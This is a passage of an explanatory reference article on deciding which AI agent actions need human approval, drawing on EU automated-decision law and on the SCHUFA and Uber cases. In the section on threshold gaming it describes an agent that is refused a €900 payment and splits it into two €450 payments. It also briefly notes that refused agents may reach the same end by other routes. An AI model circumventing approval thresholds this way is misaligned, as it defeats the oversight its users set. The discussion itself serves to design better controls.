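# Deciding which AI agent actions need human approval: lessons from the law on automated decisions

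## Which decisions and which agent actions need a person

Human approval means that a machine's decision or action has no effect until a person confirms it. French law has restricted fully automated decisions about people since 1978, and EU law since 1995. Developers of AI agents now face a similar problem, because they have to decide which actions an agent may carry out alone and which need a person's approval. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying a bill, and carries them out through software tools.

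A woman applies on a bank's website for a loan of €8,000. A program turns her income, address and payment history into a score, finds that it is below the bank's cut-off and sends her a refusal within seconds. No employee has seen the application. In another case, a consultant tells an AI agent to prepare a client's quarterly figures and send them. The agent has read the spreadsheet, written a message, attached the file and filled in an address, but has not yet sent the message. If the address belongs to another client with a similar name, sending it will give that client the figures.

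The bank can reverse its refusal next week, although the flat the applicant wanted may be gone by then. The consultant can't reliably recall an email once the agent has sent it. Another difference is that the bank's program makes a decision about the applicant, while the agent works for the consultant. The consultant would approve the email, but a mistake harms the client.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

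The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), covers the loan. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Article 22 therefore applies only if there is a decision, it is fully automated, and its effect is serious. The rest of the GDPR still applies when any of these conditions is missing.

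The GDPR does not define "decision", and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the word broadly enough to include some credit scores (the SCHUFA judgment, discussed in the next section). For the other two conditions, the usual starting point is the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), or WP251. The Working Party was the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection regulators. It revised the guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the revised version.

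The Working Party's guidelines illustrate "solely" with two loan examples. If a person decides on the loan with the help of a machine-made profile, the decision falls outside Article 22. If an algorithm decides and the system delivers the answer without a prior and meaningful human assessment, the decision falls inside it. Putting an employee between the algorithm and the applicant is not enough by itself, because a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If the employee routinely applies automatic profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

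A working definition of meaningful human involvement is therefore review, before a decision takes effect, by someone with the ability, information and authority to change it. A solely automated decision is one made without such review.

Legal effects are the easier half of the remaining condition. The guidelines' examples include the cancellation of a contract, the denial of housing benefit and refusal of entry to a country. For effects of similar weight, the Working Party looked at whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Access to credit, health care, jobs and university places could all qualify. It admitted that the line is hard to draw precisely, and its advertising examples show why. An advert for a mainstream fashion shop, aimed at women in Brussels between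 25 and 35, will normally fall below the threshold. Repeated adverts for high-interest loans, aimed at someone already in financial trouble, may rise above it. The same technique can thus produce a significant decision for one person and a trivial one for another. (A significant decision, here and below, is one with a legal effect or an effect of similar weight; some laws list the kinds instead.)

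Article 22(2) makes three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Automation does not count as necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The Working Party accepted, however, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to sift them.

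When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for people to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. When the exception is that a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also require either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

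*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) points out that people therefore have two quite different roles. A person must take part before the decision if no exception applies, but need only step in afterwards, on request, if the contract or consent exception applies. A bank that can show necessity may therefore refuse the loan by machine, provided that a person reviews the case when the applicant asks. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations in how its algorithms managed riders, including the lack of these safeguards.

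The meaning of "right" in Article 22(1) is also disputed. The Working Party read the provision as a general prohibition, which protects people whether or not they do anything. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni has argued that it is a right to object, which would protect only those who use it. Dutch district courts have followed the Working Party. Agent designers face the same question about defaults when they decide whether a confirmation step is on from the start or users must find it and switch it on.

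Legal limits on automated decisions are older than the GDPR. Under the French data protection law of January 1978, courts could not base a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and public bodies and companies could not base a decision involving such a judgement solely on one. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the "solely" test across Europe, for processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR's drafters added "similarly" before "significantly affects", so the effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one. Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 15 as "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented", and they report that critics compare its GDPR successor to Swiss cheese because of its many exceptions.

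Article 22 may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they would turn the article into a statement of when automated decisions are permitted, and would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention might become a formality. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027. The 2016 wording remains the law until Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

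### How an agent acts, and where the approval gate sits

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to ordinary software and a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. The software sends the model the user's instruction and the list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send_email" with an address, a subject and a body. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and runs the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or someone stops it.

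In the consultant's case, the agent might go through the loop four times, to open the folder, read the spreadsheet, create the attachment and send the email. Only the email reaches anyone outside the office.

An approval gate holds a tool call before it runs and shows it to a person. If the person approves, the call runs. If the person refuses, the software returns the refusal to the model, which continues, possibly by a different route to the same end. Because the gate is part of the surrounding software, it can work even when the model misinterprets the task or is manipulated by a hostile web page. But it covers only what passes through it. If one tool can run any command on a computer, a single approved call may set off dozens of operations that the person never saw.

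Most agent actions never reach a person, because users and developers set standing rules. Each rule allows a whole class of actions, blocks it, or requires a person to approve each action in it.

Requiring approval before an action is only one form of human control. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper, which Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, describes four, and each has a rough counterpart in agent design.

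| When people exercise control | The Commission's example | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the output takes effect | Only a person may reject a claim for social security benefits | An approval gate before an email goes out |
| After it takes effect | A system may reject a credit card application, but a person must be able to review it | A user looks through changed files and restores old versions |
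| During operation | A person can stop a driverless car that is not safe | A user watches the agent and interrupts it |
| At the design stage | A driverless car stops when visibility is poor | A standing rule that blocks all payments |

Review after the fact suits file changes if the software keeps old versions. It comes too late for the email, and interrupting the agent works only if someone is watching just before it sends. The remaining options for the email are an approval gate or an outright block.

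### When asking pays

Gates take time, and people sometimes refuse things they should have allowed. Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends on a few quantities. The following rule is this reference's own simplification, with no authority in law. Asking pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·r·V

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, and L is the loss if the agent carries out a wrong action. The catch rate d is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a reviewer, human or automated, refuses. The burden of asking is c, mostly time and interruption. The chance that the reviewer refuses a good action is r, and V is the value lost when that happens.

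The rule compares the expected loss with and without a gate. Without one, the expected loss from mistakes is p·L. A gate prevents a share d of that loss, which is the left side of the rule. The right side is the expected loss that the gate adds. Each question adds c, and in the 1 − p of cases where nothing was wrong, the reviewer still rejects the action with probability r, which loses its value V.

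To take invented figures for the consultant's email, suppose the agent gets the address or attachment wrong in 2% of emails, at an average loss of €300. The consultant catches half the mistakes, spends €1 worth of attention on each question, and wrongly refuses 5% of good emails, each worth €10. The left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × 300, or €3, and the right side is 1 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 10, or €1.49, so asking is worthwhile. If the consultant catches only 20% of mistakes, the left side falls to €1.20 and asking costs more than it saves. The break-even catch rate is about 25%.

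The catch rate could realistically be low, because people pay less attention when they are asked to approve many actions. This approval fatigue makes d depend on how often the software asks. The rule treats each action separately, so it understates the harm done by trivial questions. A prompt about opening a folder, for example, also weakens the check on the email that follows. (The section on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives measured catch rates for one product.) The rule accounts for irreversibility through L, which is small for a mistake that someone can undo in a minute.

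The larger omission is fairness and dignity, which the law also protects. If a scoring program never made an error, p would be zero and the rule would never call for a person. Article 22 would still apply, and the refused applicant could ask for a human, state her case and contest the outcome. Lazcoz and de Hert, drawing on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, trace the provision partly to a fear of the situation in Kafka's *The Trial*, where a man faces an authority he cannot reason with. The rule also doesn't specify whose losses L includes. A bank that counts only its own will value a wrongful refusal at the interest it forgoes, perhaps a few hundred euros, whatever the refusal does to the applicant.

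### Gaming, nominal involvement and two ways to draw the line

Any threshold creates an opportunity for threshold gaming, which means arranging or describing a process so that it falls just outside a rule while its effect stays the same. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above €500, and its agent pays a €900 invoice in two parts of €450. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model that is refused a €900 payment may try two smaller ones as the next way to complete the task.

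Nominal human involvement means that a person formally approves a decision but has little real influence on the outcome. For example, a bank clerk might have to confirm 300 refusals before lunch with only the score on the screen. In the rule above, d would then be close to zero. Bad faith can cause this, but so can automation bias, the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice, which Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) describes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. He adds that people may also follow the advice to reduce their own responsibility, and concludes that many discrimination risks are similar whether or not a person signs off. This calls into question the word "solely" in Article 22, because a great deal of law depends on a difference that may be slight in practice.

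The last choice is how to state the threshold. A list-based definition names each covered decision or action, as in "ask before sending email, deleting files or paying", while a principle-based definition gives a general test to apply case by case, as in "ask before anything that is hard to undo". Article 22 of the GDPR is principle-based, though a recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble gives online credit refusals and fully automated recruitment as typical examples. The EU's AI Act combines a list of high-risk uses with a general rule for safety components in regulated products.

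Users can read a list in advance, and software can enforce it by matching tool names. But the list above does not cover the consultant's agent sharing the client's figures through a public link, because no email is sent. The principle does cover it, but requires a judgement each time about what counts as hard to undo. Often that judgement is made by the same party the threshold is supposed to restrain, such as a bank classifying its own decisions or a model classifying its own tool call.

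## The SCHUFA judgment: when a score counts as the decision

The bank in the loan example computed its own score, but German lenders often buy one from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that predicts how likely consumers are to pay and sends the result to its business customers. SCHUFA lends no money and has no contract with the consumer, so Article 22 of the GDPR applies to it only if a score sent to another company can count as a decision about a person. The EU's Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that such a score can count as a decision.

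### The refused loan

The judgment, reprinted with Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, calls the applicant OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score, which *To Score Is to Decide* (Genicot, 2023) gives as 85.96%, and outlined its method. The method groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. SCHUFA would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

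The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges there doubted SCHUFA's account of its own role because they thought the score normally determines whether a lender will contract with someone, and on what terms. They asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

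### How the Court reached its answer

The Court took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. It held that "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation, citing a recital in the GDPR's preamble under which a decision "may include a measure". Automation was not in dispute, since SCHUFA's software produced the score and everyone agreed that this was profiling (the automated evaluation of personal aspects of someone's life).

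The Court assessed the score's effect on OQ using the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". Such a score significantly affects the applicant, even though the bank, rather than SCHUFA, sends the refusal. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

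Genicot remarks that the Court seems to have swapped two of its conditions. The disputed point was whether SCHUFA decides anything, but the Court answered it mostly in discussing effects. Although this makes the reasoning harder to follow, it also shows that the judgment depends on what banks do with the score. The Court gave little weight to SCHUFA's description of its own product.

The Court then considered what would happen if scoring were only a preparatory act. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe it to her, but generally could not provide it, because only SCHUFA knows how it calculated the score. The Court saw this as a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent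 Article 22. On these points it followed its Advocate General's Opinion, *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (Pikamäe, 2023).

Dividing the work this way is a form of threshold gaming, even if nobody intends it. Credit agencies date back to the 1800s, so lenders did not start using them to escape the GDPR. But if the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, any company could have had a supplier do the part of a decision that matters and kept only the formal step for itself.

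The Court of Justice also settled the dispute over the word "right" in Article 22(1) by reading the provision as a prohibition. A score that counts as a decision is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought the only possible basis for an exception was section 31 of Germany's data protection act, but had serious doubts about it because that section regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

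According to Noguera, a bank employee made the final decision to refuse credit. The judgment contains no such finding and mentions only a third party that refused the loan. The Court did not examine how carefully anyone there had looked at the application, so the judgment is weak authority on what makes a review meaningful. It matters for human approval because, if the bank relies on the score strongly enough, the automated decision already exists when the score arrives, and an employee's signature afterwards does not remove it. Noguera reports that companies had generally assumed that having a human take the final step kept a credit application outside Article 22.

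### How much reliance is "strongly"?

The Court described the bank's reliance on the score in three ways. The bank "draws strongly" on the score, it refuses applicants with low scores "in almost all cases", and the score plays a "determining role". Only "draws strongly" appears in the formal ruling. The Court gave no percentage and did not say whether a bank that refuses 70% of low scorers would also meet the test.

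A refusal rate is also a poor measure of how much a bank relies on a score. Suppose 200 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off and the bank refuses 192 of them, or 96%. Low scores tend to go with low incomes and old debts, so the bank might have refused 180 of them without seeing a score. A better test would compare applicants just above the cut-off with otherwise similar applicants just below it. If the bank refuses 20% of those just above and 95% of those just below, the score accounts for most of the refusals near the cut-off. If the rates are 60% and 65%, the score is one factor among several. The Court did not ask for such a comparison, because in a preliminary ruling it interprets the law and takes the facts from the national court.

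The finding also covers only refusals. A low score nearly always led to refusal, but nobody found that a high score nearly always led to a loan. A bank might carefully review every applicant above the cut-off, and its score could still be an automated decision about those below it. This matters for any system that filters, because people may properly review what gets through while nobody reviews what the system rejects.

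In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing call the ruling's factual premise questionable. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors other than the score. They think the ruling will be hard to apply, and that it applies to other providers only when their output is critical to someone else's decision. They also suggest courts might treat cases differently when the person affected can get an explanation anyway.

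The objection about the contracts is not very strong. A clause telling lenders to consider other factors is evidence of what the agency wants them to do, but the Wiesbaden finding concerned what banks actually do. The test also does not require the score to be the only factor. A bank can check income and employment on every form, as its contract requires, and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The objection about the ruling's scope is stronger, because the Court tied its conclusion to "circumstances such as those at issue", and a score that lenders treat as one item among many falls outside the ruling.

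The judgment does not settle who must prove how a lender uses the score. The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which is a reason to put the burden on the agency. But the agency can reply that it has to show compliance with Article 22 only if that article applies. The applicant is the least able to prove how the score was used, because she knows only about her own refusal and would need the lender's figures for hundreds of applications. A data protection authority can demand records from both the agency and the lender, so it could compare the lender's decisions on applicants just above and just below the cut-off.

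A credit agency may not know whether its score counts as a decision. Genicot points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it and only a piece of information when another does. Landlords, employers and insurers may use it too. Yet some of the agency's duties to inform people arise before any of these uses, so it would have to know in advance how its customers will treat the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

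Such a rule would be easier to apply, and an agency could not avoid it by arguing that its customers make the decisions. But it would also cover scores that hardly affect anyone, and Article 22 would prohibit them unless an exception applied, which is a far heavier burden than the American duty to disclose. As a middle course, agencies could make customers report how often they lend to people with low scores. The agency would then know how much its customers rely on the score, provided that they report honestly. Customers have an obvious reason to understate their reliance, and so does SCHUFA, which said after the judgment that its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive on its own.

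### What followed in Austria and Germany

The first major test outside credit came two weeks later and concerned Austria's public employment service, the AMS. Its program estimated each job-seeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education and work history, and sorted people into three groups. People in the good-prospects group had at least a 66% chance of three months' work within seven months. Those in the poor-prospects group had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years, and everyone else was in the middle group. Counsellors could change a person's group, which influenced what support that person could get. The most expensive help was aimed at the middle group.

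Austria's data protection authority stopped the program in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that counsellors made the final decision. On 21 December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling, citing SCHUFA. It held that the calculation could itself be the decision under Article 22 if it largely determined which group people ended up in, even if a counsellor made the final decision. The lower court therefore had to examine how much the calculation influenced counsellors in practice.

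The AMS case weakens the narrow reading of SCHUFA. The AMS both calculated the chances and used them, so no second organisation was withholding the explanation, yet the Austrian judges still applied SCHUFA's reasoning. The case also shows how much depends on evidence of what counsellors do in practice. The AMS could point to instructions telling counsellors not to adopt the result unthinkingly, but these have the same weakness as a credit agency's contract terms, since a counsellor with ten minutes per person may well leave the result unchanged.

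In February 2024 the German government proposed a new section 37a of the data protection act to give scoring a firmer legal basis. It would have barred agencies from using names, home addresses, social network data and bank account transactions. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early. German civil courts have reached different results on claims for damages against SCHUFA. Some found a breach of Article 22, while others dismissed claims because the claimants could not show that a refusal had depended on the score.

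The Court of Justice returned to credit scores on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the scoring company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The company need not hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be enough. It might instead explain how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. The ruling makes the right that SCHUFA had refused to OQ useful in practice, because an applicant who learns that she was turned down over a wrong address can contest the decision.

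### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory systems

SCHUFA's defence has a counterpart in the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including credit scoring and the filtering of job applications, and imposes duties on them such as technical documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

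- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It carries out a preparatory task for one of the listed assessments, such as translating or indexing files.

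The exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk even if they only do preparatory work. This limit would have decided SCHUFA's case. A credit score profiles a person by evaluating their economic situation, so its producer cannot use the exemption by saying that the bank decides.

Providers can still game the exemption, because they assess their own systems before selling them. A company might sell recruitment software in three modules. One extracts jobs and dates from CVs, another calculates years of experience and gaps in employment, and the last sorts the candidates. The company can describe the extraction as a procedural task and the calculation as preparation. It can sort the candidates with a fixed formula written by its staff and argue that this module is not AI. The employer still receives a ranked list and interviews the top five.

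Several rules make this harder. The ban on exempting profiling is the strongest, because profiling covers any automated evaluation of things like performance at work, and an authority can assess what the modules do together. The provider must also document why it considers the system exempt and register it in an EU database, so that authorities have something to check. They can fine a provider they find has misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An employer who uses an exempt tool for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Apart from the ban on exempting profiling, though, these rules all depend on an authority having time to investigate.

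The AI Act and the SCHUFA judgment apply much the same test at different times. Under the Act, the provider predicts from the system's intended purpose whether it will materially influence decisions, while under SCHUFA a court looks back at how customers used the output. Because the provider makes its prediction before customers use the system, it has more certainty, but the prediction can be wrong if users come to rely on the system more than anyone planned.

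For now, the AI Act's test matters less than the GDPR's, because the duties for the listed high-risk uses do not yet apply. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the member states' final approval, and according to Cornelißen, the postponement has been in force since July. The Commission had also proposed to drop the registration requirement for exempt systems, which would have left authorities with less to check, but the member states wanted to keep it.

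### What the Digital Omnibus would change in Article 22

The data protection part of the Digital Omnibus is still a proposal in December 2026. The Commission's version of Article 22(1) states when automated decisions are allowed, while the Council of the EU (2026), in a presidency draft of 21 May, restored "the right not to be subject to" them. Because SCHUFA treats that right as a prohibition, the two versions differ less than they appear to. A rule that forbids automated decisions unless an exception applies has the same effect as one that allows them only if a condition is met.

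The exception for contracts matters more. At present a company has difficulty showing that automation is necessary if an employee could reasonably have made the decision. A recital in the same Council draft keeps the Commission's view that a company can automate a decision even if an employee could have made it. If that survives, banks could automate loan refusals more freely, with a person involved only afterwards and only if the applicant asks. Credit agencies might benefit too, because the exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", and Boardman and Lölfing think it is arguable that a score is necessary for the loan contract between consumer and lender.

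Parliament may take a different view. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations with the member states and the Commission cannot begin until Parliament as a whole has settled its position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

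### When an agent filters and a person approves

On the day of the SCHUFA judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority applied it to AI more generally. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the authority compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often prepare decisions for others to make. Boardman and Lölfing object that an AI system's output may be only one factor in the final decision. The two positions are compatible, since both depend on how much weight the human decision-maker gives to the output.

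Suppose an AI agent helps a manager hire an accountant. It reads 400 applications, ranks them and drafts invitations to the top five candidates. The manager must approve each email before the software sends it. She reads the five CVs carefully, approves three invitations and refuses two.

The manager's review of the five was meaningful. But the other 395 people lost their chance of an interview when the agent left them off the shortlist. This did not trigger the approval gate, which applies only to tool calls, because the model can rank applications and leave people out just by producing text. If the manager never opens the remaining applications, a low rank leads to rejection in every case, and in SCHUFA "almost all" cases was enough. If losing the chance of an interview is a significant effect, as it may well be, the agent has made 395 automated decisions before the first approval prompt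 appears.

The catch rate in the first section's rule does not reflect this problem. The manager may catch every bad invitation, but her catch rate for wrongly excluded candidates is zero because she never sees them, and more prompts about emails would not help. The same problem arises outside data protection law. When an agent compares sixty suppliers and asks its user to approve a purchase from one, the user can choose only between that supplier and none. Article 22 would not cover the supplier companies because it protects natural persons.

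A designer can require human approval for the filtering step itself. Before the agent drafts any invitations, the software could show the manager the criteria, how many people each one excludes and a way to open the excluded applications. It could also mix ten randomly chosen rejected applications in with the five shortlisted ones, without marking them. If the manager would invite one of the ten, that suggests, very roughly, that the agent has passed over about 40 suitable people. This sample tests the ranking, but it does not give the other 385 applicants a human review. Where Article 22 requires one, someone with the authority to overrule the agent has to look at each application before the rejection takes effect.

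## The Uber and Ola judgments: when human review is only symbolic

Before Uber permanently removed a driver for fraud, two employees had to look at the case and agree. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human involvement, so Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same arrangement and held that the decisions to remove three of the four drivers who had sued were solely automated.

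Drivers brought three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian company with a similar taxi app. Most of the drivers were British and one was Portuguese, and they were members of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) or had its support. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to the union's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. The drivers wanted their data and an explanation of how the companies' algorithms managed them. The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, so the courts had to examine what the human reviewers did.

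### Two courts, the same reviewers

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud and passed suspicious cases to a risk team in Kraków. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary from a foundation that collects labour law, Uber deactivated a driver only if two members of the team agreed. The district court held that the decision was not automated because people made the final decision.

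On appeal, Uber gave a fuller account, which the law firm BDK Advokati sets out in *Uber judgment*. The software applied dozens of rules to detect different kinds of fraud. Under internal protocols, employees then had to analyse other facts and circumstances to confirm fraud or rule it out. As Uber described it, this process resembles the meaningful review in the Working Party's guidelines.

Uber did not explain to the Court of Appeal how its employees had influenced the outcome in these cases. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted drivers 1, 2 and 4 or let them give their side, and the messages telling these three that their accounts were closed did not say what they had done wrong. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The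 court concluded that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

Driver 3 lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found that this was enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Neither court seems to have known how long the employees spent on a case or how often they disagreed with the software. This lack of evidence hurt the drivers in the district court, but it hurt Uber on appeal. Vice's *Landmark ruling forces Uber to share data with drivers in the Netherlands* reports that, after the 2021 rulings, the drivers' organisations complained that the district court had "unduly" placed the burden of proof on workers. The Court of Appeal in effect put it on Uber. That seems right, because only Uber had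 the case files, and a driver could not prove what the two employees in Kraków had failed to read.

The interview is weaker evidence of meaningful human review than the court's reasoning suggests. It shows that somebody spent time on driver 3 and gave him a chance to add facts, but not that anything he said could have saved his account. A company that learned only to interview drivers could schedule a five-minute call before every deactivation and change nothing else.

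The judgment also shows that requiring a person's involvement does not ensure meaningful review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human involvement by their causal role. A person is a gate if the system cannot produce a decision without them, and a switch if the system goes ahead by default and they can only step in. By Uber's account, its employees were a gate, since no permanent deactivation for fraud could happen without them. The paper counts a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", but adds that people also need the capacity, information and authority to make their position effective. An approval gate in an agent product therefore guarantees that someone has to click, but not that they can review the action effectively.

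The SCHUFA judgment, eight months later, added a second way to challenge such a process. The Amsterdam court asked whether the reviewers did any real work. Under SCHUFA, a court could also ask how strongly the reviewers relied on the software's signal. If they confirmed nearly every signal, the signal itself might count as the decision.

### Which practices affected drivers enough

In 2021 the district court found that one practice, Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings, involved solely automated decisions with a significant effect. It was the first Dutch court to recognise a right to have the logic of such a decision explained (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Oddly, this meant an Ola driver who lost part of a fare could demand an explanation, but an Uber driver who lost their account could not, because two employees had signed off on the decision.

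The same court held that Uber's "batched matching" system, which pairs passengers with drivers, was automated but had no legal or significant effect. *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the four factors the court used to assess significance: the sensitivity of the data, whether the effect was temporary or permanent, its influence on the drivers' conduct or choices, and how much money was at stake.

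The Court of Appeal set the threshold lower. It treated ride matching, fare calculation, driver ratings and Ola's fraud probability score (an estimate of how likely a driver is to commit fraud) as automated decisions covered by the GDPR's right to an explanation. Either result on matching is defensible, depending on what counts as one decision. A single match is worth a few euros, but a year of matches largely determines a driver's income. Designers of agents face the same choice when they set an approval threshold. If the threshold applies to each action separately, an agent can send a thousand messages without approval because each is too trivial to need it.

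Both companies argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Appeal ruled that this could not justify withholding all information. The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and their relative weight, at least in aggregate. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

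The appeal judgments left companies a reason to game the threshold by keeping a nominal reviewer. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. On the Dutch reading, adding a human reviewer removes both the prohibition and the duty to explain, so the people affected have less information to show that the reviewer does nothing.

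### How regulators judge the review

The Dutch data protection authority tried to close this gap with draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it put out for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm, and to use it when a case calls for it. The second requirement goes further than a job description can. A company can write authority into a protocol, as Uber did, but it needs records of overruled cases to show that anyone uses it. (The United Kingdom and Spain have their own criteria for reviewers, covered in later sections.)

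In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned the years 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

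This fine gives little guidance on what makes a review adequate. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that worked on the case, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". The decision therefore covers steps that the authority believed nobody reviewed. The two summaries list no finding on the permanent deactivations for fraud, where Uber had its two reviewers. Unless a court overturns it, the case establishes that even a temporary block can be a significant decision when it stops someone's income.

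Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The number of drivers is relevant to the size of the fine, but whether a person reviewed those 126 cases is a separate question of fact. A log of who opened each file, and when, would do much to show whether that review took place.

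A Portuguese decision from before 2022, about a university's use of exam proctoring software, deals more directly with nominal review. Staff had the power to make the final decision, but that did not necessarily take the process outside Article 22. The Future of Privacy Forum draws the same conclusion from the Austrian AMS case and a Dutch case about gun licence applicants. In its view, reviewers also need clear instructions or training on when to follow the system's recommendation. Without them, a teacher has little basis for disagreeing when the software flags a student for looking away from the screen.

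### Article 14 of the AI Act and automation bias

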